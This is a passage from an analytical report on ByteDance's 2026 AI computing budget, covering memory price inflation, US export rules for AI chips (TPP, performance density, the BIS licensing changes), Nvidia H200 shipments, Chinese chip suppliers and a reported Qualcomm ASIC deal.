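The right value of *p* depends on the memory prices ByteDance expected in December. By May, TrendForce's forecasts for the first two quarters implied that server DRAM would cost on average about 2.75 times its late-2025 price over 2026, even if prices stopped rising after the second quarter. If the December plan assumed no increase, *p* is about 2.75. ByteDance may instead have allowed for the 55–60% increase that TrendForce forecast for the first quarter before raising its forecast in February. In that case, memory turned out about 1.75 times as expensive as planned.

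Under these ranges, higher memory prices would add 7.5% to 40%, or 12 to 64 billion yuan, to the cost of the December plan. The lower end explains less than a third of the 40 billion yuan increase. The upper end is larger than the whole increase, and would mean that the May budget bought about 11% less hardware than ByteDance planned in December.

The upper end is unlikely, though, because it assumes that all memory prices rose as fast as those of server DRAM, and HBM prices rose much more slowly in 2026. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue had nearly doubled in a year, while revenue from DDR, the usual type of server and PC memory, had grown by 500%. Buyers can also use less memory. TrendForce noticed that some were replacing 96 GB and 128 GB modules with 32 GB and 64 GB ones.

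Microsoft is a more direct comparison. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* attributes about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion to higher component costs. Without them, Microsoft would have planned to spend $165 billion, so higher prices added about 15%. Adding 15% to ByteDance's December plan would be 24 billion yuan, or 60% of the increase.

The 15% figure could be too high or too low for ByteDance. Microsoft's component costs include more than memory, so 15% would be too high for memory alone. But industry sources identified Microsoft as one of the customers with a long-term contract from Samsung, and ByteDance may have paid more without one. ByteDance did have some chance to fix its prices early, because Chinese cloud companies were negotiating annual contracts in January.

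The best guess is that memory prices explain somewhat more than half of the 25% rise. If costs rose 15%, the May budget would buy about 9% more hardware than the December plan, a much smaller increase than the 25% rise in spending suggests.

### Why memory can't explain $70 billion

Higher memory prices can't account for the rise from 160 billion yuan to $70 billion. The upper end of the estimate, with *s* at 23% and *p* at 2.75, brings the December plan to about 224 billion yuan, or $33 billion. Even if memory made up 30% of the plan and ByteDance bought all its memory at the prices TrendForce expected for the end of 2026, 3.7 times those of a year earlier, the total would be only about 290 billion yuan, or $43 billion.

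Even if memory prices quadrupled, the increase alone would triple the cost of the December plan only if memory made up two-thirds of it. But 53% of that plan was for AI processors. Memory would have to account for all the remaining spending, including buildings and cooling, plus more than a third of the spending on processors. No known cost breakdown gives memory a share close to two-thirds.

If ByteDance spent $70 billion on assets for 2026, most of the increase would be for additional computing. Even if higher prices had raised the cost of the December plan by 40%, $70 billion would buy about twice as much hardware as that plan called for.

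In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for the nine cloud providers' capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) lists three reasons: complete servers would cost more, shortages were pushing up quoted prices for parts, and some suppliers wanted customers to pay in advance. None of these means the companies will get more computing for the extra money. Advance payments move spending to an earlier date without necessarily raising the price.

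Advance payments for memory probably would not explain much of the difference of about $40 billion between the May budget and $70 billion either. The commitments in Micron's 26 agreements average about $1.2 billion each.

EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October forecast that revenue across the AI server market will rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number of servers grows by only about 36%. These figures imply that the average server would cost about 41% more. Part of the increase pays for faster chips, so it isn't all inflation, but a company that keeps its budget flat in 2027 can expect to receive far fewer servers.

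### Whether Chinese memory makers help

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker. In July 2026, TechNews' *長鑫存儲獲字節跳動逾 70 億美元五年期大單，為掛牌上市後營運添柴火* (2026) reported market talk that CXMT had won a five-year contract from ByteDance worth more than $7 billion. Tencent had signed a similar deal with CXMT a month earlier for more than 20 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *CXMT and Tencent reportedly reach $2.94 billion DRAM supply agreement* (2026).

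ByteDance's contract with CXMT would come to about $1.4 billion a year if spread evenly. If memory accounts for 30–47% of the May budget at current prices, ByteDance needs $9–14 billion of memory a year, and CXMT would supply between a tenth and a sixth of that by value. The contract makes ByteDance a little less dependent on the Korean and American memory makers.

There is little sign that buying from CXMT makes the memory cheaper. CXMT's gross margin was 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), so making the chips cost 13 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. ByteDance might have negotiated a discount for such a large order, but a company with that margin is not selling most of its memory cheaply.

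CXMT may help more in later years. It is building a plant in Shanghai as part of a plan to double its output of DRAM wafers, although its next-generation products were yielding few usable chips in early 2026, according to China Money Network's *China’s Cxmt Secures $3 Billion Memory Supply Deal with Tencent* (2026). The same article describes contracts with upper and lower price limits as normal in the industry. If ByteDance's contract has such limits, they would protect it from further increases but might also keep its price high after the market falls.

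For now, CXMT is too small to meet the demand. Its share of worldwide DRAM revenue was 9% in the third quarter, down from 10% in the second. According to *Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance reportedly seek 10-year DRAM deals* (Wang, 2026), the three companies were seeking long-term server DRAM contracts from Samsung and SK hynix in October, with some requests running to 2035. These requests suggest that they could not get enough memory from Chinese suppliers.

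## Which AI chips ByteDance can buy for use in China

ByteDance can install a foreign AI chip in mainland China only if the US Commerce Department licenses the export and the Chinese authorities allow the import. In 2026 the US approved far more chips than China let in, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping to China. ByteDance could therefore spend only a small part of its budget on Nvidia chips for use in China. The main alternative was Chinese chips, which are mostly slower and hard to get in large numbers.

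### How the US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, lists AI chips in an entry called 3A090. In October 2023, a rule in the Federal Register (2023) replaced an earlier test with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Both depend mainly on a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

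MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and most of a neural network's computing consists of these operations. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Speeds on manufacturers' data sheets already include this doubling, so multiplying them by the bit length is enough.

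The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, usually twice as many at half the length, and multiplying the operations per second by the bit length cancels this out. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

Nvidia's H200 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by a data-centre contractor. Its TPP is therefore

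**989.5 × 16 = 15,832**

With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second and the TPP stays the same. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes that half of a model's weights are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS uses the speed without this shortcut. Using the advertised figure would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, twice its real value.

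Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres, counting only dies with modern, non-planar transistors. Without this measure, a chipmaker could stay under the TPP limit by selling a smaller version of the same advanced chip, and the buyer could connect several to make up the difference. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, which puts it in 3A090.a even though its TPP is half the main limit.

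| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The H200 is far over the limits, with a TPP more than three times the 3A090.a threshold and a density of about 19. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 BIS rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no change to these limits among the main changes.

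### What BIS changed in January 2026

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant showed good reason for an exception. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

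The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into practice on 15 January with its rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule left the limits in 3A090 unchanged, so the H200 still needs a licence. But BIS now decides case by case on exports to China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

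The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, easily meets both conditions. The MI325X narrowly meets them, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to Introl. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS would still presume denial.

Exports also have to meet conditions unrelated to the chip's speed. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The seller has to certify that exports won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, and the buyer has to control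 who can use the chips remotely.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States before sending it to China. This also lets the US government collect its 25%, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

ByteDance can get a case-by-case review for H200s that it will use in China. But if it wants to put the same chips in its own data centre in, say, Malaysia, BIS presumes it will deny the licence because the company's headquarters are in Beijing.

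### The H200 from approval to halt

ByteDance could make little use of a US licence without Beijing's consent, which Beijing was still withholding on 9 May, when the South China Morning Post reported the May budget. Two months later, Feng (2026) wrote in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was reportedly about to allow limited purchases. Analysts told the newspaper that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry, and that Beijing was still focused on self-sufficiency.

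On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. BIS doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

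The first known deliveries to ByteDance came in the summer. On 18 August the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China in the preceding weeks. Reuters' summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), adds that the US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, and regulators had told them they could ship it to Hong Kong.

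Hong Kong suits both US export rules and China's import rules. US export law treats it as part of China, so H200s bound for Hong Kong can qualify for the case-by-case review that a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia can't get. But Hong Kong has its own customs border, so chips sent there don't count as imports into the mainland.

Hong Kong can't power most of the licensed chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Two companies using their full allowances would need at least twice that. The city also has little space for new data centres.

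Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China in the autumn. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors about the halt on 17 November, after sales of $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so Technopolis News went further than she did when it presented the halt as Nvidia's choice to abandon the Chinese market.

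There are at least two plausible reasons for the halt. Technopolis News reported that China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, so Nvidia may have had few orders left that it could fill. The halt also became public one day after BIS released its new rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls the same day. Under that much political scrutiny, Nvidia may well have given up a small business to protect its larger one.

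Two days after Kress spoke, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released licence records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals came within six months. Mast objected to sales to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. His objection affects how the committee presented the figures, but the figures come from the government's licence files.

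| Stage | AI chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD, all buyers in China |
| Approved by BIS | more than 879,000 | Nvidia and AMD, all buyers in China |
| Sold by Nvidia before the halt | about 120,000 | $2.4 billion at an assumed $20,000 per chip |
| Cleared for ByteDance | up to 100,000 | H200s |
| Received by ByteDance by mid-August | about 10,000 | H200s in mainland China |

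The third row is a rough estimate. If buyers paid more than $20,000, perhaps to cover the government's 25%, Nvidia sold fewer chips than estimated. Even so, Nvidia probably sold about one chip for every seven that BIS had approved for the two companies together. Many of those chips may have gone to Hong Kong, since mainland deliveries were small in August.

### What ByteDance planned to buy from Nvidia

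The Financial Times first reported ByteDance's plan for a trial order in its 23 December 2025 article on the December plan. ByteDance wanted 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each, or about $400 million in total, if it could get them. The order would have used about 3% of the 85 billion yuan that the December plan set aside for AI processors.

About a week later, on 31 December, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's chips in 2026 if the H200 could be sold in China. This is more than the 85 billion yuan allocated to all AI processors in the plan reported earlier in December. The two reports can still be consistent, because that allocation could rise if access to Nvidia's chips improved. The 100 billion yuan is best read as what ByteDance wanted to spend under favourable conditions.

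Those conditions never came about. At $20,000 each, 100 billion yuan would buy roughly 700,000 H200s, seven times as many as the US cleared for ByteDance and not far below the number BIS approved for all of China. Some of the money might have been for networking equipment or for chips to use abroad, but that would hardly explain such a large difference.

By August, ByteDance had received 10,000 H200s on the mainland, only half as many as in its trial order. Those 10,000 chips would have cost about $200 million, less than 1% of the May budget.

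### Chinese chips

The May budget gave Chinese chips a larger share than before. Feng said this was because ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies want to reduce geopolitical risk, and because Beijing has called on them to use more domestic semiconductors. The report of the budget doesn't give the share or make clear whether the comparison is with the December plan or the previous year's spending.

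Huawei and Cambricon are the leading Chinese suppliers of AI chips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to make about 500,000 of them in 2026 and that ByteDance accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders. If Cambricon met that target and ByteDance kept its share, ByteDance would get more than 250,000 chips, although many would be older or slower models. Neither supplier has confirmed the size of ByteDance's orders.

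ByteDance has also started buying from smaller companies. It bought tens of thousands of AI processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chipmaker, at what two sources called a favourable price, according to Liu (2026) in the South China Morning Post. It was in talks with other Chinese chipmakers too. Analysts put Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame in the same second tier as Iluvatar.

A company would normally prefer to write software for one or two kinds of chip, so ByteDance's interest in so many suppliers suggests that Huawei and Cambricon couldn't meet its needs. It may also have wanted to bargain for lower prices, which would fit with the discount from Iluvatar. Custom chips, such as those in its deal with Qualcomm, are another way to depend less on any one supplier.

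The US formula makes it easy to compare Chinese chips with Nvidia's. The figures below come from the manufacturers' specifications. For the Ascend 950PR, they are the figures Huawei announced in September 2025, before the chip went on sale.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 3,200 |
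| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1,600 |

On paper, the Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's processing performance and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. It has little more than a third of the processing performance of the B200, which is the more relevant comparison for ByteDance's competition with American companies. Bandwidth matters a great deal for chatbots because a chip has to read much of the model from memory for every new token, and it can sit idle much of the time if its memory is slow.

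Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for recommendation systems and for the stage of inference in which a model processes the prompt, both of which need less bandwidth than generating the answer. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems, so it may get more out of the 950PR than the chip's weak specifications in this table suggest.

Peak figures also don't account for software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have had nearly two decades to find and fix its problems. Huawei has its own platform, CANN, and the smaller Chinese chipmakers have theirs. Engineers have to adapt a model's code to each platform and tune it to run efficiently. This work is easier to justify for inference, since ByteDance runs the same few models billions of times and can spread the engineering cost. Training is harder to move to a new platform because it ties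 thousands of chips together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the whole run.

If the analysts were right that Beijing let in some H200s to ease a shortage of computing for training, officials probably didn't think Chinese chips could meet that need in mid-2026. Technopolis News also reported that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

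Even where Chinese chips are good enough, there may not be enough of them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Measured by TPP, that equals about 485,000 H200s, and all of Huawei's customers have to share them. BIS approved 879,000 chips for China. If most of those were H200s, the licences covered well over one and a half times the computing power of Huawei's planned 910C output.

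The US controls also limit how many chips the Chinese companies can make. They cover high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT was still struggling with its next-generation memory in early 2026. Chinese designers also have trouble using advanced factories abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, leaves many foreign chip designers fewer ways to show a factory that their product isn't a restricted AI chip. This pushes more Chinese designers towards SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, whose limited advanced capacity already serves Huawei and Cambricon.

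### Whether the controls hold ByteDance back or redirect its money

Supporters believe the controls keep China behind. In April 2026, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said after a classified briefing that the controls "have strengthened America's advantage". On this view, ByteDance can't buy the best chips whether its budget is $30 billion or $70 billion.

Critics answer that the money will instead go to Chinese chipmakers, which can use it to catch up. James (2026) argued in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that it was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had taken over the market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long made a similar case for selling to China, and had a commercial interest in making it.

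The evidence from 2026 suggests that the controls reduced how much computing ByteDance could buy more than they reduced its spending. ByteDance raised its budget in May, when it still couldn't import the H200. Higher memory prices explain part of the increase, but ByteDance would have had little reason to raise its budget if it had given up on buying enough chips. It would probably have got more computing for the same money if it could have chosen its chips freely, judging by how much it had wanted to spend on Nvidia's.

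ByteDance could spend less than planned if it can't get enough chips, which is what happened to Tencent in 2025.

The larger share for Chinese chipmakers in the May budget and the purchase from Iluvatar are also good evidence that money is moving to them. But the H200 is a poor example of US controls causing the shift, because Washington had approved the sales and Beijing blocked most of them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware, according to Technopolis News. So more US licences in 2026 would probably have made little difference to how ByteDance divided its money within mainland China.

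The US controls still affect that decision. They keep out Blackwell chips, which Beijing might find harder to refuse than the H200 because no Chinese chip comes close to them. They also make any American supplier unreliable. In less than a year, ByteDance's access to the H200 went from presumed denial to a large clearance and then to a halt. A company planning data centres that will run for five years or more has good reason to pay for a slower chip that it can keep buying.

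The chip shortage also affects which of the 2026 spending figures is more believable. Suppose ByteDance spent 53% of its budget on AI processors, as in the December plan, and half of that in China. Under the May budget, it would need about $8 billion of chips for China. The 100,000 H200s it was cleared to buy would cover about $2 billion, leaving $6 billion for Chinese suppliers. At the $70 billion ceiling, those suppliers would have to provide more than $16 billion of chips to one customer, which seems unlikely in a year when Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were competing for the same factories and memory. If ByteDance spent much more than the May budget, most of the extra money probably went abroad.

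## The Qualcomm deal and ByteDance's own chip design

ByteDance also looked for foreign AI chips slow enough to need no US licence, which would avoid the 25% fee and the laboratory tests that come with an H200 licence. Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026, the day before it reported the $70 billion ceiling, that ByteDance had agreed to buy millions of ASICs from Qualcomm, an American company best known for smartphone chips. Neither company has confirmed the deal, and no source has named the chip.

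### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance would buy the ASICs to run its AI agent software, and that Qualcomm would help turn a chip ByteDance had already designed into one that a factory could mass-produce. Quartz attributes the second claim to a separate source, so it may come from only one person.

Qualcomm declined to comment and ByteDance didn't reply. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Singh in *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*. Qualcomm's shares still rose by as much as 8.3% during the day and closed about 5% higher.

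Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, had told investors in April that the company was working with customers on CPUs, inference accelerators and custom ASICs. He spoke only of "engagement" and named no customers. Asia Tech Review later described an announced deal, which goes further than Amon's statement.

On 24 June, Reuters reported that Qualcomm was still in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance. *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two sides had signed nothing and that three of the four sources stressed that the outcome was uncertain. One source said the talks involved video processing units, with mass production planned for the end of the year. The Standard's *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip design services to ByteDance* adds that the chips would use technology from AlphaWave Semi, a specialist in high-speed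 connections that Qualcomm bought in 2025.

These talks were probably about a different product. A video processing unit compresses and converts video, which ByteDance has to do for every upload to TikTok and Douyin, but it doesn't run AI agents. *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips* (Sunil, 2026) also treats the supply deal and the design talks as separate. Still, Bloomberg's sources may have described a deal before anyone had signed one.

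### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance had been working on custom chips for years. *TikTok owner ByteDance talks with US tech firm Broadcom* (Huang, 2024) reports that by June 2024 Broadcom, an American chip designer, was already supplying it with a 7-nanometre AI processor. The two companies were then discussing a more advanced 5-nanometre custom chip, or ASIC. Fast Company Middle East's *TikTok owner ByteDance and Broadcom are developing an advanced AI chip* reports that this chip would comply with US export restrictions and that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, would make it. ByteDance was therefore discussing a chip designed to fit the US limits at least two years before the Qualcomm deal.

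In February 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing its own inference chip and talking to Samsung about making it. ByteDance wanted samples by the end of March and at least 100,000 chips during the year, possibly rising to 350,000, according to TechNode's *ByteDance said to be developing AI chip* (2026). The talks also covered memory, so Samsung could have helped with shortages of both chips and memory. ByteDance denied the reports, according to The American Bazaar.

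ByteDance is also designing a CPU. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing three sources, that the company had used an early version internally since late 2025 and aimed to finish the next one by early 2027. Mass production would follow in the second half of 2027. Qualcomm was helping to speed up the work and secure capacity at a chip foundry.

Nobody has said which of these designs Bloomberg meant by the finished chip. The new CPU doesn't fit, because its design was still incomplete a month later. The inference chip fits better, because ByteDance expected samples in March and could well have had a complete design by May. If Bloomberg meant the inference chip, ByteDance may have wanted Qualcomm's help because the talks with Samsung had gone badly, though that is a guess.

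### How a chip can stay under the US limits

The US limits apply to a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, but not to its memory capacity. Because of the density test, a designer can't simply aim for a TPP just below 4,800. Dividing the TPP by the density limits gives the smallest processor area that keeps a data-centre chip outside both paragraphs of 3A090.

| TPP | Processor area needed to stay outside 3A090 |
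|---|---|
| below 1,600 | any |
| 1,600 | more than 500 mm² |
| just under 2,400 | more than 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | more than 1,500 mm² |
| just under 4,800 | more than 3,000 mm² |

Standard chipmaking equipment can print a single die of up to about 860 square millimetres. A chip with one die therefore has to stay below a TPP of 2,400, and a small one has to stay below 1,600, about a tenth of the H200's 15,832. A larger chip can use its extra area for on-chip memory, which lowers its performance density and is also useful for inference. The October 2023 rule also allows sellers to export some chips in paragraph 3A090.b to China after notifying BIS, so the "legally acceptable" thresholds could be slightly higher than the table suggests.

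Such a chip can still be good at inference. Suppose it has a TPP of just under 1,600, which means about 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and can read 500 gigabytes per second from memory. It runs a 20-gigabyte model with 20 billion parameters.

The chip has to read the whole model from memory to write each token, which limits it to 25 tokens per second for a single user. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 40 billion operations, so writing 25 tokens per second takes about one trillion operations per second. This uses half a percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity, because most of the time goes to reading the model from memory.

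If many people use the model at once, the chip can read the model once and generate a token for each of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 200 simultaneous users. In practice, the chip also has to read each user's earlier conversation, which uses more bandwidth. So a limit on arithmetic restricts this stage of inference much less than it does training or the processing of long prompts.

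ByteDance already buys different chips for different kinds of work. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips*, it uses Huawei's chips mainly for training and Cambricon's for more demanding inference, while Iluvatar's are suited to heavy online traffic. An inference-only chip from Qualcomm would fit this division of work without replacing the H200.

### Qualcomm's published chips and the cost of using many

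Qualcomm has published figures for three data-centre products. Those for the AI200 and AI250 come from its announcement in October 2025.

| Product | Memory | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 128 GB, read at 548 gigabytes per second | 870 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 150 watts |
| AI200 | 768 GB per card | 160 kilowatts per rack, due in 2026 |
| AI250 | more than 10 times the effective bandwidth, according to Qualcomm | 160 kilowatts per rack, due in 2027 |

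The announcement gave no arithmetic speed for the two newer products, so their TPP can't be calculated from it. The Cloud AI 100 Ultra card has four chips, each with a TPP of about 1,740. That is slightly above the lowest threshold, so each chip's legal status depends on its area.

ByteDance may not be getting any of these published products, which are only a guide to what Qualcomm can build. Amon listed custom ASICs separately from inference accelerators, and Bloomberg's sources spoke of ASICs.

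The AI200's most unusual feature is its 768 gigabytes of memory per card, more than five times the H200's 141. Qualcomm uses LPDDR, a low-power DRAM common in phones, instead of HBM. LPDDR is slower, but the US controls on HBM don't cover it. Because it is still DRAM, a card with this much of it is expensive to build in 2026.

How much extra power ByteDance would need depends on the workload. The Cloud AI 100 Ultra has about twice the peak arithmetic performance per watt of the H200. But it would take nine cards, drawing 1,350 watts, to match the memory bandwidth of one 700-watt H200, so the older Qualcomm card needs nearly twice the power to generate tokens. Two million such cards would draw 300 megawatts before cooling, more than four times as much as the 100,000 H200s that the US cleared for ByteDance.

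The cost of networking is harder to estimate. If a model doesn't fit on one card, several cards have to share it and exchange results many times for every token, so a slow connection leaves them all waiting. A large memory on each card reduces this problem, and AlphaWave's technology could help with the rest. ByteDance would still need more cables, switches and server slots than it would with fewer, faster chips.

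The software cost is mostly fixed, so a large order spreads it over more chips. But ByteDance would add another platform to those of Nvidia, Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar, and each needs people who know it well.

### What a foundry has to check

Qualcomm and ByteDance have no advanced chip factories of their own, so a foundry such as TSMC would have to agree to make the chips. Bloomberg reported that manufacturing partners would not break US rules as long as the chips stayed within the performance limits. It is difficult for the foundry to know whether the chips meet those limits.

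A foundry sees dies before they are packaged, and another company can later join two that look harmless separately into one powerful chip. TSMC learned this from Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chips later turned up inside Huawei's AI processors. The House Select Committee on China says that Huawei used Sophgo as a front to obtain millions of restricted dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 (Moolenaar, 2026).

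BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires a foundry to presume that any chip made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can drop that presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the foundry or a trusted packaging company establishes that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher for some chips without HBM from 2027.

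A 750-square-millimetre chip is large enough to pass the density test with a TPP of almost 2,400, but a modern chip of that size would have far more transistors than the 30 billion limit allows. Nvidia's H200 has 80 billion on a slightly larger die. On its own, ByteDance could probably get approval only for a smaller and slower chip.

This may be one reason ByteDance wanted Qualcomm as a partner. BIS put Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek on its first list of approved designers, so TSMC can accept their orders more easily. It is less clear whether BIS would regard Qualcomm as the designer of a chip that ByteDance had already finished. If it didn't, a foundry that relied on Qualcomm's status would be taking a serious legal risk.

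For much of 2026 it was also unclear whether the rule applied at all. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden-era regulation that the foundry rule refers to. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, asked BIS in August 2026 to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force, though he acknowledged that many in the industry already seemed to follow it. Alper reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department and TSMC did not respond to questions.

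The BIS rule of November 2026 partly answers Moolenaar, because BIS would hardly have made the presumption harder to overcome if it thought the foundry rule no longer mattered. The change makes a partner like Qualcomm more valuable to ByteDance.

### The dispute over chips designed for the limits

The case for the sale is that Congress and BIS chose to restrict powerful chips, so Qualcomm would be following the rules by selling chips below the legal limit. Qualcomm would also earn money that would otherwise go to Huawei or another foreign supplier, and the chips would do little to help ByteDance train its most advanced models.

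The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* calls the arrangement "politically defensible" for this reason. It also states as fact that ByteDance's own chip "is being engineered" to stay inside the limits, whereas the versions of Bloomberg's report by Singh and Quartz say only that the deal is lawful if the chips are slow enough. No one outside the companies has the figures to check whether they are.

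Critics worry more about chips that Chinese companies order from foundries without revealing who they are for. BIS said on 31 May that exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence. According to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said this left a gap because a front company could still order custom chips directly from TSMC. On 8 June, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to close the gap. They wrote that controls that fail in this way "offer no meaningful protection to American national security".

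In July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information on how the administration was enforcing the AI chip controls (*Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Alper reports that the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga also criticised Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, over similar concerns.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply directly to the deal Bloomberg described, because ByteDance would be buying openly from an American company and the senators were concerned about advanced chips. A better objection is that the limits apply to each chip and not to the total computing power. Two million chips with a TPP of just under 1,600 would have as much peak computing power as about 200,000 H200s, twice the number the US cleared for ByteDance. They would be a poor substitute in training, where so many small chips would spend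 much of their time exchanging data, but they could be valuable for serving a chatbot or an AI agent to millions of people.

The Qualcomm chips do little to undermine the export controls if the controls are meant only to slow the training of the most powerful Chinese models. But if they are also meant to limit how widely Chinese companies can offer AI, a limit on each chip can't do that when a customer buys millions. Qualcomm could publish the chip's TPP and die area, which would at least settle whether the sale is lawful.

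Beijing could also object to imports of the Qualcomm chip, as it did to most H200 imports, since a Qualcomm chip made by TSMC would be just as foreign. ByteDance could avoid that problem by using the chips abroad. A chip outside 3A090 needs no licence under that entry to go to a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia, whereas BIS would presumably refuse a licence to send an H200 there.

### From the deal to December

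The Next Web expected deliveries to increase through 2026 and 2027. By early December, no report seems to have confirmed any deliveries or US licensing decision on the chips. If the chips are below the limits, there would be no such decision to report.

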